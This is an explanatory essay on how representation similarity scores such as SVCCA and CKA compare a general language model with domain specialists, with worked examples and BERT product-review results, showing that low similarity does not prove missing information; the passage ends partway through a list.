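# What a low representation similarity score says about the information a model stores

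## Comparing a general model with a specialist, and what a low score can mean

A neural network converts each input into long lists of numbers before producing an output. Researchers compare these lists between networks to find out what the networks have learned. Sometimes they compare a model trained on many kinds of data with a model trained on only one of those kinds. If the two produce similar numbers for the same inputs, researchers usually infer that the broadly trained model holds the specialised information too. Differences between the numbers are harder to interpret.

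In *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) trained one language model on 50,000 Amazon reviews, 10,000 from each of five product categories: books, clothing, electronics, home and kitchen goods, and films and television. They trained another model of the same design on only the 10,000 book reviews. Both models learned to guess words hidden from a review. The researchers then measured how similar the two models' internal numbers were on book reviews that neither had seen in training. Zhao (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Decomposing Neural Representations and Analyzing Specialization*, reports a similarity of 0.36 in the last layer, on a scale with a maximum of 1. This figure does not show whether the five-category model holds less information about books than the specialist does.

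### What the method compares

Both models follow the design of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. BERT has an embedding layer, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers, followed by twelve more layers. At every layer, each word's representation is a list of 768 numbers, called a vector. In the later layers, this vector depends on the surrounding words, so "ending" has one vector in a complaint about a novel and another in a remark about a warranty. Researchers stack the vectors for many inputs into a matrix with one row per input. An input can be a single word or, as in later work on larger models, a whole instruction.

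The general model is trained on the mixture, and the specialist control is trained on one part of it. Zhao and colleagues call them the experimental model, E, and the control model, C, terms borrowed from clinical trials. The parallel is loose because a trial compares outcomes between two groups of patients, while this method compares only the models' internal representations.

A similarity score reduces the two matrices to one number, usually between 0 and 1. The fortieth number in one model need not mean the same thing as the fortieth in another, so the score cannot be computed by matching column with column. The 2022 study used SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), which looks for combinations of columns that rise and fall together in the two models. A common alternative, CKA (centred kernel alignment), measures how much the two models agree on which inputs are similar.

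The method has four steps:

1. *Define the subpopulations and train the models.* A subpopulation is any part of the data that the researcher can mark off, such as a topic, a language or a task. The general model trains on everything and each specialist on one part. The general model's training data include every example that the specialist saw, so what separates the two is the additional material from elsewhere.
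2. *Extract representations of common inputs.* Both models process the same test examples from one subpopulation, and the researcher records their vectors at a chosen layer.
3. *Compute the similarity score* for the two matrices.
4. *Compare the scores* across layers and subpopulations, to find where the general model resembles the specialist and where it departs from it.

The 2022 paper called this method "subpopulation analysis". Its present name, MOSSA (model-oriented sub-population and spectral analysis), appears in *Layer by Layer* (Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, 2024). That paper applied the method to Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, and replaced the product categories with more than 60 language tasks. Zhao's doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh then used the name for both studies and a third on 33 languages.

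The usual way to find out what a representation contains is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the vectors. Probes need a performance measure, and sentiment analysis and translation use different ones, so Zhao and colleagues argue that one cannot easily compare how much a model knows about the two. A similarity score is appealing because it has the same scale for every task. In the thesis, Zhao offers the analogy of a person who speaks many languages. If this person's brain activity during French resembles that of someone who speaks only French, it suggests that the polyglot has a dedicated brain area for French.

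The analogy also shows the method's weak point, because a polyglot whose brain activity looks quite different may speak French perfectly well. Zhao treats the specialist as "a ground truth" for how a model should represent its part of the data, and the method needs an assumption like this to count distance from the specialist as a deficit. But the specialist on books learned from 10,000 reviews and the general model from 50,000, so where they differ, the general model may have found a better way to represent a review.

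### The two readings and the rule for choosing between them

Zhao and colleagues take a high score to indicate that the general model stores information specific to the domain, because the specialist learned only from that domain's data. They give two possible explanations for a low score. The general model may be able to handle the domain's data without explicitly storing information specific to it (the generalisation reading), or it may be unable to store that information, for example because it lacks capacity (the capacity reading).

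The generalisation reading is plausible for product reviews. One reviewer complains that a book had no proper ending and another that a kitchen product has no handles, and both name a part of the product and say what is wrong with it. A model that has learned this pattern from all five categories could guess many of the hidden words in a book review with little knowledge specific to books. There is good evidence that networks can generalise in this way. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello. When they removed a quarter of the possible lines of play from the training data, the model had no stored examples of the missing positions, but it still chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary games, compared with 99.99 per cent for the model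 trained on the full data.

The capacity reading is that the five categories have to share a fixed number of parameters, which leaves too few for books. Someone who accepts this reading would want a larger model, or would keep the specialist for book reviews. The generalisation reading gives no reason to change the model.

Zhao and colleagues write that the choice is "subjective" and depends on whether one finds the general model's performance on the domain satisfactory. The thesis repeats this rule unchanged three years later. The rule gives no standard for "satisfactory", although the specialist's own performance would be an obvious one. It also applies to the model as a whole, whereas each score belongs to a single layer. The researchers acknowledge that in a network with many layers, it is hard to determine how much any one of them contributes to performance. So when they compare layers,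 they set performance aside and discuss only how much domain-specific information a layer encodes.

*Layer by Layer* interprets low similarity in two different ways. For translation and summarisation, Llama 2 before any further training had low similarity to the specialists, and Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that its original training had not been enough to encode these tasks. After they trained the model on all the tasks together, its similarity to many specialists fell in layers 1 to 9, and they concluded that the model had learned more general representations in those layers, which the tasks share. Both conclusions may be correct, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which interpretation applies in each case, and the second conclusion relies partly on other research into models trained on several tasks.

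Both readings assume that the specialised information is absent from the general model, and they differ only in how they explain its absence. Whether it is absent depends on what one means by storing information.

### Three senses of "stores the information"

Information is *readable* if someone who has the representation can recover it, typically with a probe. It is *used* if the model's output depends on it, so that changing the relevant part of the representation changes the output in the expected way. It is *arranged as in the specialist* if the model's vectors correspond to the specialist's vectors for the same inputs. The distinction between readable and used is well established. *Representation in large language models* discusses a version by the philosopher Harding (2023), who requires both that a pattern of activity carries information about a property and that the system uses this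 information to perform a task.

Information can be easy to read from a system even when it plays no part in how the system is used. In an example from the same paper, a printed map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory, but nobody uses that information to find their way. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme example of the opposite case, homomorphic encryption, which is a technique for computing with data while they remain encrypted. The encrypted information determines every step of the computation, yet no simple probe could recover it.

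A model can also store information that is readable and used but arranged differently than in the specialist, and this case matters more for interpreting a low similarity score. Lampinen and colleagues give an example based on experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024). The researchers trained small networks to answer two yes-or-no questions about a row of binary inputs. The answer to the easy question depended linearly on the inputs, while the answer to the hard one depended on them in a highly nonlinear way. The networks answered both without error on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in the representations and the hard feature for only about 5 per cent.

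The researchers then compared these networks with specialists in each question using representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, compares which inputs each model treats as alike. The two-question networks appeared very similar to the specialists in the easy question and very different from the specialists in the hard one, although they had learned the hard question completely. They contained and relied on the information for the hard question, but someone with only the low score and the two readings to choose from would have concluded that it was missing. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann showed this reliance in one such network by shifting its representations along the direction that separated "yes" from "no" on the hard question. The shift reversed the network's answers to that question but, unless it was extremely large, did not change its answers to the easy one.

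Rarity had a similar effect to difficulty. A feature present in 10 per cent of the training examples took up less of the representation than an equally difficult feature present in half of them, even though the network identified both perfectly. Specialised material is often rare in a mixed training set, so a general model might store it well even if it accounts for little of the variation in the model's vectors.

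These experiments show that a score can be low even when learning is complete, but not how often this happens in language models, because the networks were small, the data was artificial and the score was not SVCCA. The researchers found related imbalances in transformers (the family that includes BERT) and in image networks, though in some of the image networks the harder feature dominated. They also found that specialists trained on the same hard question did not look particularly similar even to one another, so a general model could hardly have matched them all.

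Two models' vectors can also be arranged similarly when neither model stores any information. In the 2022 study, the general model and the specialist started from identical weights, so their similarity was exactly 1 before either had processed any reviews or stored anything about books. The score directly measures only arrangement. A high score between trained models is still indirect evidence that information is readable, because a probe that works on the specialist's vectors should often work on vectors that closely correspond to them. However, a low score is not evidence that the information is unreadable.

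### Explanations that the two readings leave out

At least three other explanations deserve consideration before anyone settles on generalisation or lack of capacity.

The information may be *stored in another form or in another layer*. The two-question networks are an example of another form. Zhao and colleagues compared each layer of the general model only with the same-numbered layer of the specialist. If the general model did at layer 8 what the specialist did at layer 12, comparing the two twelfth layers could miss it.

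The model may *never have learned the information, although it had room for it*, because it saw too few examples or training stopped too early. The 2022 study contains a hint of this. The full-size general model's prediction error on held-out reviews (its cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) was 4.012 after training on 5,000 reviews and 2.16 after training on 100,000. The number of parameters was the same, so size cannot explain the poor result with less data.

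Finally, the score may be *an artefact* of the measurement, unrelated to what the model learned. Networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, also score lower against each other in their last layer than in their first, although Zhao and colleagues judged this effect too small to explain the whole decline in their trained models.

| Explanation of the low score | Is the specialised information in the general model? | Expected performance on the specialised data |
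|---|---|---|
| Generalisation reading | Little or none | Good |
| Capacity reading | Missing, for lack of room | Poor |
| Stored in another form or layer | Yes | Good |
| Never learned, although there was room | Missing, for lack of learning | Poor |
| Artefact of the measurement | Either | Either |

The rule of satisfactory performance uses only the last column. If the general model does well on book reviews, it may have generalised, or it may have stored the information in a form the score does not detect. If it does badly, it may have been too small or insufficiently trained. More than one row can apply to the same model. For example, it might handle the ordinary language of book reviews through patterns common to all reviews but not have learned the names of authors and publishers.

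## How similarity scores are computed and what they cannot tell apart

SVCCA and CKA both start from the two models' matrices for the same $n$ inputs, $X$ for the specialist and $Y$ for the general model. The matrices may have different numbers of columns. Before computing either score, the researcher subtracts each column's mean, so that the column records only how its values vary across inputs.

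A *direction* is a weighted sum of columns, and its *variance* is the spread of its values across the inputs. The scores differ mainly in how they treat directions with little variance. Zhao used CKA instead of SVCCA for Llama 2, so those scores measure something slightly different from the scores on product reviews.

### SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced the score to compare layers within and between networks. It takes three steps:

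1. *Discard the faint directions.* A standard matrix operation, singular value decomposition, rewrites each matrix as a set of uncorrelated directions in order of variance. The researcher keeps the smallest number that together account for 99 per cent of the variance: $k_X$ directions for the specialist and $k_Y$ for the general model. Call the reduced matrices $X'$ and $Y'$.
2. *Match the remaining directions.* Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for the direction in $X'$ and the direction in $Y'$ whose values correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and continues until the smaller matrix has no directions left. The correlation of pair $i$ is

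$$\rho_i = \max_{a_i,\,b_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(X'a_i,\ Y'b_i)$$

3. *Average the correlations:*

$$\mathrm{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{\min(k_X, k_Y)} \sum_i \rho_i$$

Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling a direction or shrinking it to a hundredth of its size does not change the result of the matching step. More generally, CCA gives the same score after any *invertible linear transformation*, meaning any rotation, stretching or mixing of the columns that can be undone. The same is true of SVCCA only if its first step keeps the same directions after the transformation. That step removes a direction if it shrinks far enough.

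Raghu and colleagues justify cutting low-variance directions by arguing that many of them are mostly noise. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, they kept only 25 of the directions that SVCCA had found in a layer of 512 units, and the network was nearly as accurate as before. This result supports the cut for information that the network needs for most inputs. It is weaker evidence about information that matters for a few inputs, because losing that information would hardly change the average accuracy.

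The division in the third step also affects what the score means. Raghu and colleagues describe comparing a layer of 50 directions with two layers of 200 directions each. Both larger layers contain the same 50 directions, but the other 150 are noise in one and useful in the other. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations in both cases, and the score is 1.0 in both because it divides by the size of the smaller layer, which is 50. Raghu and colleagues present the first step as the remedy, since it removes low-variance noise and so reveals how many directions each layer really has, but it doesn't change the score. Only the number of retained directions differs between the two cases, so a researcher has to report it separately.

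### Linear CKA

CKA compares pairs of inputs instead of matching directions. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into the study of neural networks, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, counts it among the most widely used measures. Its usual version, linear CKA, also takes three steps:

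1. *Compare every pair of inputs within each model.* The researcher multiplies the two inputs' vectors number by number and adds up the products. The result is large if the model represents the two inputs alike. Doing this for all pairs gives two tables with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, $XX^\top$ for the specialist and $YY^\top$ for the general model.
2. *Compare the two tables.* The researcher multiplies each entry of one table by the matching entry of the other and adds up the products.
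3. *Normalise.* Dividing by the overall size of each table brings the result between 0 and 1.

The same number follows from a shorter formula, in which $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\ \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers.

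Kornblith and colleagues rewrote the formula in terms of directions, which makes the difference from CCA clear. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of direction $i$ in the specialist, $\mu_j$ the variance of direction $j$ in the general model, and $r_{ij}$ the correlation between the two directions. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

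CCA adds up the squared correlations between the two models' features without weighting them, while CKA weights each one by the product of the two features' variances. If a feature has a tenth of another feature's variance in both models, it has a hundredth of the other's influence on the CKA score.

| Change to one model's representations | CCA | SVCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating them, or reordering the columns | Same score | Same score | Same score |
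| Multiplying everything by one constant | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| Stretching some directions more than others | Same score | Same score if the cut keeps the same directions | Score can change |
| A reversible but nonlinear change | Score can change | Score can change | Score can change |

Researchers disagree about the third row. Raghu and colleagues wanted a score that ignores stretching, and there is a good argument for this. The next layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so stretching a direction and shrinking the corresponding weights to match leaves the network's output unchanged.

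Kornblith and colleagues reply that scale carries information about how a network has learned. Training fits high-variance directions first, and networks with different random starting weights end up with similar high-variance directions. A score that ignores scale cannot distinguish two networks that agree only in their highest-variance directions from two that agree only in their lowest-variance ones. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds the example of batch normalisation, a common invertible linear transformation that rescales a layer's columns. It changes how a network behaves, so it is not obvious that a score should ignore it.

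To support their case, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks of identical design from different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the layer in the same position. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time. SVCCA found it 9.9 per cent of the time, or 15.1 per cent with squared correlations. In transformers the gap largely disappeared, and all the scores passed the test. The test shows whether a score can match corresponding layers, not whether a layer contains a given piece of information. For the second question, the argument for ignoring scale is stronger, because shrinking a direction does not delete the information it carries.

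### Agreement averaged over many possible targets

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connected these scores to the information that one can read from a representation. Suppose that someone wants to read a *target* $z$ from the specialist's vectors. A target is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each input, such as 1 for every review of a novel and 0 for every other review. A *linear readout* estimates the target by taking a weighted sum of the columns, $Xw$. Harvey and colleagues define the best weights $w$ as those that maximise

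$$\frac{1}{n}\,z^\top X w\ -\ \frac{1}{2}\,w^\top G\,w$$

The first term rewards a readout that agrees with the target. The second term is a penalty, and the matrix $G$ determines what it penalises. The researchers use the same method to find the best readout of that target from the general model. They multiply the two readouts together, input by input, to measure how far they agree, then average this agreement over many possible targets.

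If the penalty is on large weights, the normalised average is exactly linear CKA. If the penalty is on readouts that vary strongly, the average is the mean of the squared CCA correlations, as long as the two models' representation matrices have the same number of columns. SVCCA discards some directions and then averages the unsquared correlations, so the result applies to it only loosely.

The targets in this average differ from the questions people usually ask about a text. Harvey and colleagues assume that a target's values for different inputs are unrelated, as if someone had assigned a random number to each review. Whether a book is a novel is one of a vast number of possible targets, and the average gives it no extra weight. If two models match on most other targets but only one contains the information about novels, the score may hardly fall. The score can also be low because the models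 differ on many targets of no practical interest.

One alternative that Harvey and colleagues mention is to choose a single target in advance, which they suggest may suit comparisons that start from a specific hypothesis. Another is to find the target on which the two models agree most or least. In an appendix, they also replace the random targets with smoother ones, which give similar values to similar inputs. Each alternative still requires a choice about which targets matter, and that choice can't be derived from the two matrices.

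### A worked example with two features

A small example shows how averaging can hide a target. Suppose the specialist on book reviews represents just two features. The general feature, $g$, is how much the reviewer liked the product. The book-specific feature, $s$, is whether the book is fiction. The features are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. In the specialist, $g$ has variance 1 and $s$ has variance 3.

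Now consider two possible general models. Model A represents both features, but $s$ only faintly, with variance 0.01 against 1 for $g$. Model B represents $g$ with variance 1 and does not represent $s$ at all. Since the features are uncorrelated, CKA needs only their variances:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(\text{specialist}, A) = \frac{1 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.01}{\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}\ \sqrt{1^2 + 0.01^2}} \approx 0.326$$

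$$\mathrm{CKA}(\text{specialist}, B) = \frac{1 \times 1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}\ \sqrt{1^2}} \approx 0.316$$

The scores differ by only 0.01, but only A contains information about $s$. Multiplying A's second column by about 17.3 reproduces the specialist's column for $s$ exactly, so without noise a linear readout recovers $s$ from A perfectly. No readout, linear or nonlinear, can recover $s$ from B, because $g$ carries no information about $s$.

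This barely affects CKA because the formula for the best readout penalises large weights, which makes the best readout of $s$ from A 300 times weaker than the one from the specialist (0.01 against 3). The two readouts correlate perfectly, but their agreement adds only $3 \times 0.01 = 0.03$ to the top of the fraction, while $g$ adds 1. A researcher who had chosen $s$ as the only target would have found a correlation of 1 for A and nothing to correlate for B. Looking for the targets with the most and least agreement would not have revealed this difference, because for both models the most agreement is on $g$ and the least is on any target unrelated to either feature.

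The table below shows the effect of making $s$ stronger in the general model while $g$ keeps a variance of 1.

| Variance of $s$ in the general model | CKA with the specialist | Can a linear readout recover $s$, without noise? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (model B) | 0.316 | No |
| 0.01 (model A) | 0.326 | Perfectly |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | Perfectly |
| 1 | 0.894 | Perfectly |
| 3 (as in the specialist) | 1.000 | Perfectly |

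Nearly all of the rise in CKA comes after the information is fully present, as $s$ becomes stronger relative to $g$. Strength can matter in practice because real systems are noisy. If noise with a variance of 0.01 affected the column for $s$, it would make up half of that column's variance in model A but only about 0.3 per cent in the specialist. So a low CKA can be a sign that information is fragile, but it does not show that the information is absent.

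SVCCA gives a different answer that is no more helpful. In the specialist, $s$ accounts for 75 per cent of the variance and $g$ for 25 per cent, so the 99 per cent cut keeps both. In model A, $g$ alone accounts for 1/1.01, or 99.01 per cent, so the cut discards $s$. Each general model then has only $g$ left, which correlates perfectly with the specialist's $g$. Dividing by the size of the smaller set, which is 1, gives both A and B a score of 1.0. Model B gets this highest possible score even though it stores nothing about whether a book is fiction, so a high SVCCA score does not prove that a model stores that information.

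The result for A depends partly on which rule from the original paper is used. The main text of *SVCCA* defines the cut by variance, while its appendix sums singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Under the appendix's rule, $g$ accounts for only 91 per cent (1/1.1) of the total in model A, so the cut keeps $s$ as well. The score is still 1.0, because both pairs of directions correlate perfectly. However, A now has two retained directions and B has one, so the number of retained directions distinguishes the models even though the score does not. Reporting this number and the rule for retaining directions therefore makes an SVCCA score more informative.

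Real layers have hundreds of directions, and few features line up as neatly as these. But the hard feature in the networks of Lampinen, Chan and Hermann was similarly faint. A 99 per cent cutoff would not necessarily remove it, but it would have little weight in CKA.

### Why the matrices cannot decide between the two readings

Suppose the general model is B and its CKA with the specialist is 0.316. Two quite different situations could produce this score.

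In the generalisation reading, the model's users want to know whether reviewers liked a book. The answer depends only on $g$, so B can answer as well as the specialist without storing $s$.

In the other case, the users want to separate reviews of fiction from reviews of non-fiction, which depends on $s$. Model B had room for only one feature, and it learned $g$ because $g$ helps with all five product categories, while $s$ helps only with books. This is the capacity reading, in which B cannot do the task but a larger model might have been able to.

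The specialist's matrix is the same in both situations, and so is B's. A similarity score is calculated from these two matrices, so it must also be the same. This applies to CKA, SVCCA and any future similarity score. Testing the models on more book reviews would not help, because the additional rows would also be the same in both situations.

To decide between the readings, we need to know what the users need the model to do and what the model could have stored under different circumstances. The matrices contain neither fact. We can learn little from the number of columns about how much of a model's room is free. A general model may use many of its columns for clothing sizes or battery life. These columns would hardly vary across book reviews, so a matrix of book reviews would not show that they were in use.

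The first situation, in which the specialist represents $s$ strongly although nothing depends on it, can arise when a model is trained on one task and used for another. The specialists in Zhao's study learned to guess hidden words, and knowing that a book is fiction helps with that, whatever people later use the model for. The situation is less plausible if guessing hidden words is itself the task of interest. Even then, a feature's variance is a poor guide to its importance, as the hard feature in the networks of Lampinen, Chan and Hermann shows.

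This argument applies only to the choice between generalisation and lack of capacity, where the matrices are the same. Models A and B have different matrices, so a suitable calculation can tell them apart. For instance, a linear regression that predicts the specialist's columns from the general model's columns explains all of the specialist's variance for A and a quarter of it for B. Someone with a low CKA can therefore learn more from the same two matrices about whether the information is present, provided there are enough inputs to rule out a good fit by chance. To learn why it is absent, they need other evidence, such as the model's performance on the task or the results of training a larger model.

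### Why equal usefulness does not require equal information

The first situation, in which B does the job without $s$, is a case of a more general result. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define two ways in which representations can match. Two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are *functionally similar* for a task $T$ if neither adds anything about the correct answer for someone who already has the other:

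$$I(T; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = I(T; Z_1 \mid Z_2) = 0$$

Here $I(T; Z_2 \mid Z_1)$ is the information about $T$ that $Z_2$ provides beyond $Z_1$. The representations are *representationally similar* if the same equations hold with the whole input in place of $T$, which means that both contain exactly the same information about the input.

Representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task whose answer is determined by the input. If $Z_2$ adds nothing about a review to what $Z_1$ provides, it also adds nothing about any fact determined by the review. Functional similarity does not guarantee representational similarity, because most tasks depend on only part of the input, and two models can both keep that part while differing in what else they keep. For example, the specialist and model B are equally useful for telling whether a reviewer liked a book, although only the specialist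 carries information about fiction. A low score, even if it correctly reflects a difference in information, therefore does not show that the general model is worse at a particular task.

Almudévar and Ortega also show that if two models are equally informative about a detailed task, they are equally informative about any coarser task derived from it. For example, two models that are equally informative about how many stars a reviewer gave are also equally informative about whether the reviewer gave more than three. The reverse does not hold, so a general model that matches the specialist on a coarse question may still lack details that a finer question would require.

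These definitions assume that someone can extract everything a representation contains, however complicated its form. Under this assumption, model A and the specialist are representationally similar because each column of one is a multiple of a column of the other, but their CKA is 0.326. To make the measure practical, Almudévar and Ortega allow only maps from a chosen *family of maps*, such as all linear maps. They find the map in the family that best reconstructs one representation from the other and record the share of variance it explains. They do this in both directions and take the lower figure. The results for the example are below, with a column of zeros added to B where a rotation needs two columns.

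| Maps allowed | Specialist and model A | Specialist and model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations, plus one rescaling of everything | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| All linear maps | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The models are the same in both rows. A linear map can enlarge the faint column without changing the other, but a rotation with a single rescaling cannot. Allowing more maps can never lower the score, because the larger family still includes the best map from the smaller one. The larger family makes no difference for model B, because no map can restore information that is missing from its representation.

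Almudévar and Ortega tested these relationships on 58 trained image models, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. Allowing more maps raised the similarity in every comparison. In the simpler networks, CKA closely followed the score based on rotations and a single rescaling ($R^2 = 0.937$, where 1 would be a perfect fit). SVCCA followed it less closely ($R^2 = 0.650$), which they attribute to SVCCA discarding low-variance directions.

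They also fed one model's representations through a trained map into the other model's later layers, a technique known as stitching, and measured how well the combined model performed. When the reconstruction score was close to 1, the combined model almost always kept more than 95 per cent of the original accuracy. It often did so at low reconstruction scores too. The study tested only image classifiers, none of them transformers, so the proofs carry over to language models but the measured frequencies may not.

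*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) trained recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, on three tasks. Both SVCCA and CKA grouped the networks by architecture, even when they had learned the same task. Harvey and colleagues describe these networks as solving the task in similar ways with different geometry. They also prove that if the distance between two representations is small after the best possible rotation, the best readouts from the two models must agree closely on average. The readouts may still agree fairly well when that distance is large, especially if the difference is spread over many directions.

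The right family of maps depends on the question. Kornblith and colleagues point out that if any reversible map were allowed, all networks that lose no information about their input would count as identical, including one that had learned nothing. If the family is too narrow, model A looks almost as deficient as model B. Linear maps are a reasonable choice for testing whether information is available to the general model's next layer, because that layer begins by applying a linear map. Rotations and a single rescaling are suitable for testing whether each feature is as prominent in the general model as in the specialist. CKA comes close to measuring this difference in prominence, but a low value is easily mistaken for evidence that the information is unavailable to the next layer.

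## The BERT experiment on product reviews that stated the problem

Choosing between the two readings requires evidence from outside the two matrices, and the 2022 study of product reviews provides some. Zhao and colleagues repeated their comparison with models of five sizes and four amounts of training data, and reported how well the general model predicted hidden words in each case. If low similarity came from limited model capacity, the smallest models should have the lowest similarity scores and make the worst predictions. They did make the worst predictions, but they usually had the highest similarity scores in the last layer.

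### How the experiment worked

Zhao and colleagues took the five product categories with the most reviews from a public collection of Amazon reviews, and kept only products with at least five reviews by people who had written at least five reviews. They call the categories *lexical domains*, because the reviews differ mainly in vocabulary. They trained all the models from scratch because Google's released version of BERT had already learned from many kinds of text, which would have blurred the difference between a general model and a specialist.

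The largest models had the standard BERT-base design, with 110 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues made four smaller versions, at 75, 50, 25 and 10 per cent of this capacity, by shortening the vectors and keeping all twelve layers. They trained models on the standard 50,000 reviews for the general model and 10,000 for each specialist, and also on 10, 50 and 200 per cent of these amounts. Each of the 20 combinations of model size and data amount had one general model and five specialists, which makes 120 models.

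Training ended when a model's loss on held-out reviews stopped improving, or after 500 passes through the data. The SVCCA scores come from 2,500 test reviews in each category.

For the full-size models, Zhao and colleagues also computed the scores after every pass through the data. The scores started at 1 and fell, with the later layers' scores falling furthest. The embedding layer's score fell least and the twelfth layer's fell most, so the rest of the study deals only with those two layers. The embedding layer ignores context, so it mainly holds information about the word itself. The twelfth layer passes its vectors directly to the part of the model that guesses the hidden word.

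The researchers repeated part of the experiment on WikiSum, a collection of how-to guides from WikiHow. They again trained on five domains (education, food, health, home and pets), but for lack of computing resources they compared the general model only with the specialist model for health.

### Similarity and prediction error on book reviews

The table gives the results for books at the standard amount of data, as Zhao prints them in his thesis.

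| Model size | Similarity, embedding layer | Similarity, last layer | General model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.61 | 4.788 |
| 25% | 0.61 | 0.38 | 2.745 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.43 | 2.451 |
| 75% | 0.77 | 0.39 | 2.435 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 2.436 |

The loss is easier to interpret as a number of equally likely words. If the researchers used natural logarithms, the default in their software, a loss of 4.788 corresponds to the uncertainty of a random choice among about 120 words, and a loss of 2.436 to a choice among about 11.

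The full-size model has the lowest last-layer similarity and almost the lowest loss. If a loss of 2.436 counts as satisfactory, the researchers' rule favours the generalisation reading. The capacity reading fits poorly, because a shortage of room does not seem to have held back the full-size model's predictions overall. Doubling the size from 50 to 100 per cent hardly changed the loss. The smallest model is the most likely to have lacked room, since its loss is much higher than that of the next size up on the same data. But its last-layer score of 0.61 is the highest in the column, so a search for low scores would miss it.

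The loss is limited evidence about performance on books. Zhao and colleagues measured it on 10,000 reviews, 2,000 from each category, and report only one figure for the whole mixture. A general model that was poor on books but good on clothing could have the same figure. The researchers must have computed each specialist's loss on its own 2,000 reviews, because they used it to decide when to stop training, but they do not report it. Their rule depends on performance on books, but the study gives neither the general model's loss on books nor the specialist's.

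From 25 per cent upwards, the larger the general model, the more its embedding layer resembles the specialist's. Its last layer, however, resembles the specialist's least at full size. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the general model uses its extra capacity to keep information about each domain's vocabulary in the embedding layer, and then differs from the specialist in the last layer, where the vectors depend heavily on context. This is a reasonable hypothesis for domains that differ mainly in vocabulary. If it is right, the full-size model stores information about book vocabulary in its embedding layer, even though its last-layer score is low.

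### How the amount of data changed the scores

Zhao and colleagues report that training on more data lowered the similarity in both layers, for every model size and domain. This is nearly true of the embedding layer, where the score fell or stayed the same at every step, but not of the last layer. The next table gives the last layer's scores for books, with the general model's loss in brackets.

| Model size | 5,000 reviews | 25,000 reviews | 50,000 reviews | 100,000 reviews |
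|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 (6.052) | 0.74 (5.541) | 0.61 (4.788) | 0.48 (3.886) |
| 25% | 0.77 (5.764) | 0.43 (3.257) | 0.38 (2.745) | 0.49 (2.354) |
| 50% | 0.59 (4.366) | 0.35 (2.758) | 0.43 (2.451) | 0.45 (2.144) |
| 75% | 0.48 (4.017) | 0.37 (2.781) | 0.39 (2.435) | 0.41 (2.149) |
| 100% | 0.44 (4.012) | 0.35 (2.786) | 0.36 (2.436) | 0.38 (2.160) |

Only the smallest model follows the stated trend throughout. For the other four sizes, the score falls and then rises. The largest rise is at 25 per cent size, from 0.38 to 0.49 when the data doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 reviews. The same doubling raised the last-layer score in all five product categories for every size except the smallest. Most of these rises are only 0.01 or 0.02, and the grids give one score per cell, with no estimate of variation between training runs. The five categories also share the same general models, so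 they are not independent tests. Even so, the score rose in all 20 cases. On the WikiSum health guides, doubling the data changed the last-layer scores by at most 0.01.

The highest similarity scores in the table belong to the models with the worst predictions. The smallest general model, trained on 5,000 reviews, has a similarity of 0.79 and a loss of 6.052, which makes it about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 425 equally likely words. It had hardly learned to predict hidden words, and its specialist was trained on only 1,000 reviews. Neither model had probably moved far from the starting weights they shared, although Zhao and colleagues did not measure this. Both models might instead have learned the same simple pattern, such as which words are common. Under either explanation, the score of 0.79 is not evidence that the general model stored much about books.

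The scores can therefore mislead as a measure of stored information. In a conference poster on the study, Zhao and colleagues state that more data results in "less domain-specific information" stored in both layers. For the full-size model, the embedding score for books fell from 0.92 with 5,000 reviews to 0.77 with 100,000. But the general model behind the second score had seen 20 times as many book reviews as the one behind the first, and its loss on the mixture was far lower, so it is unlikely to have known less about books. The researchers attribute the fall to a growing absolute gap between the two training sets, since every book review added to the specialist's data comes with four reviews of other products in the general model's data. This would explain why the models grew more different without any loss of information about books, but not why the last layer's scores later rose.

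### Common words and words specific to books

Since the domains differ mainly in vocabulary, Zhao and colleagues also computed the scores separately for two groups of words:

- *Domain-specific words* appear in at least 20 reviews in one category and in no more than 10 reviews in all the other categories together. Examples for books are "publishers", "appendix" and "socialism".
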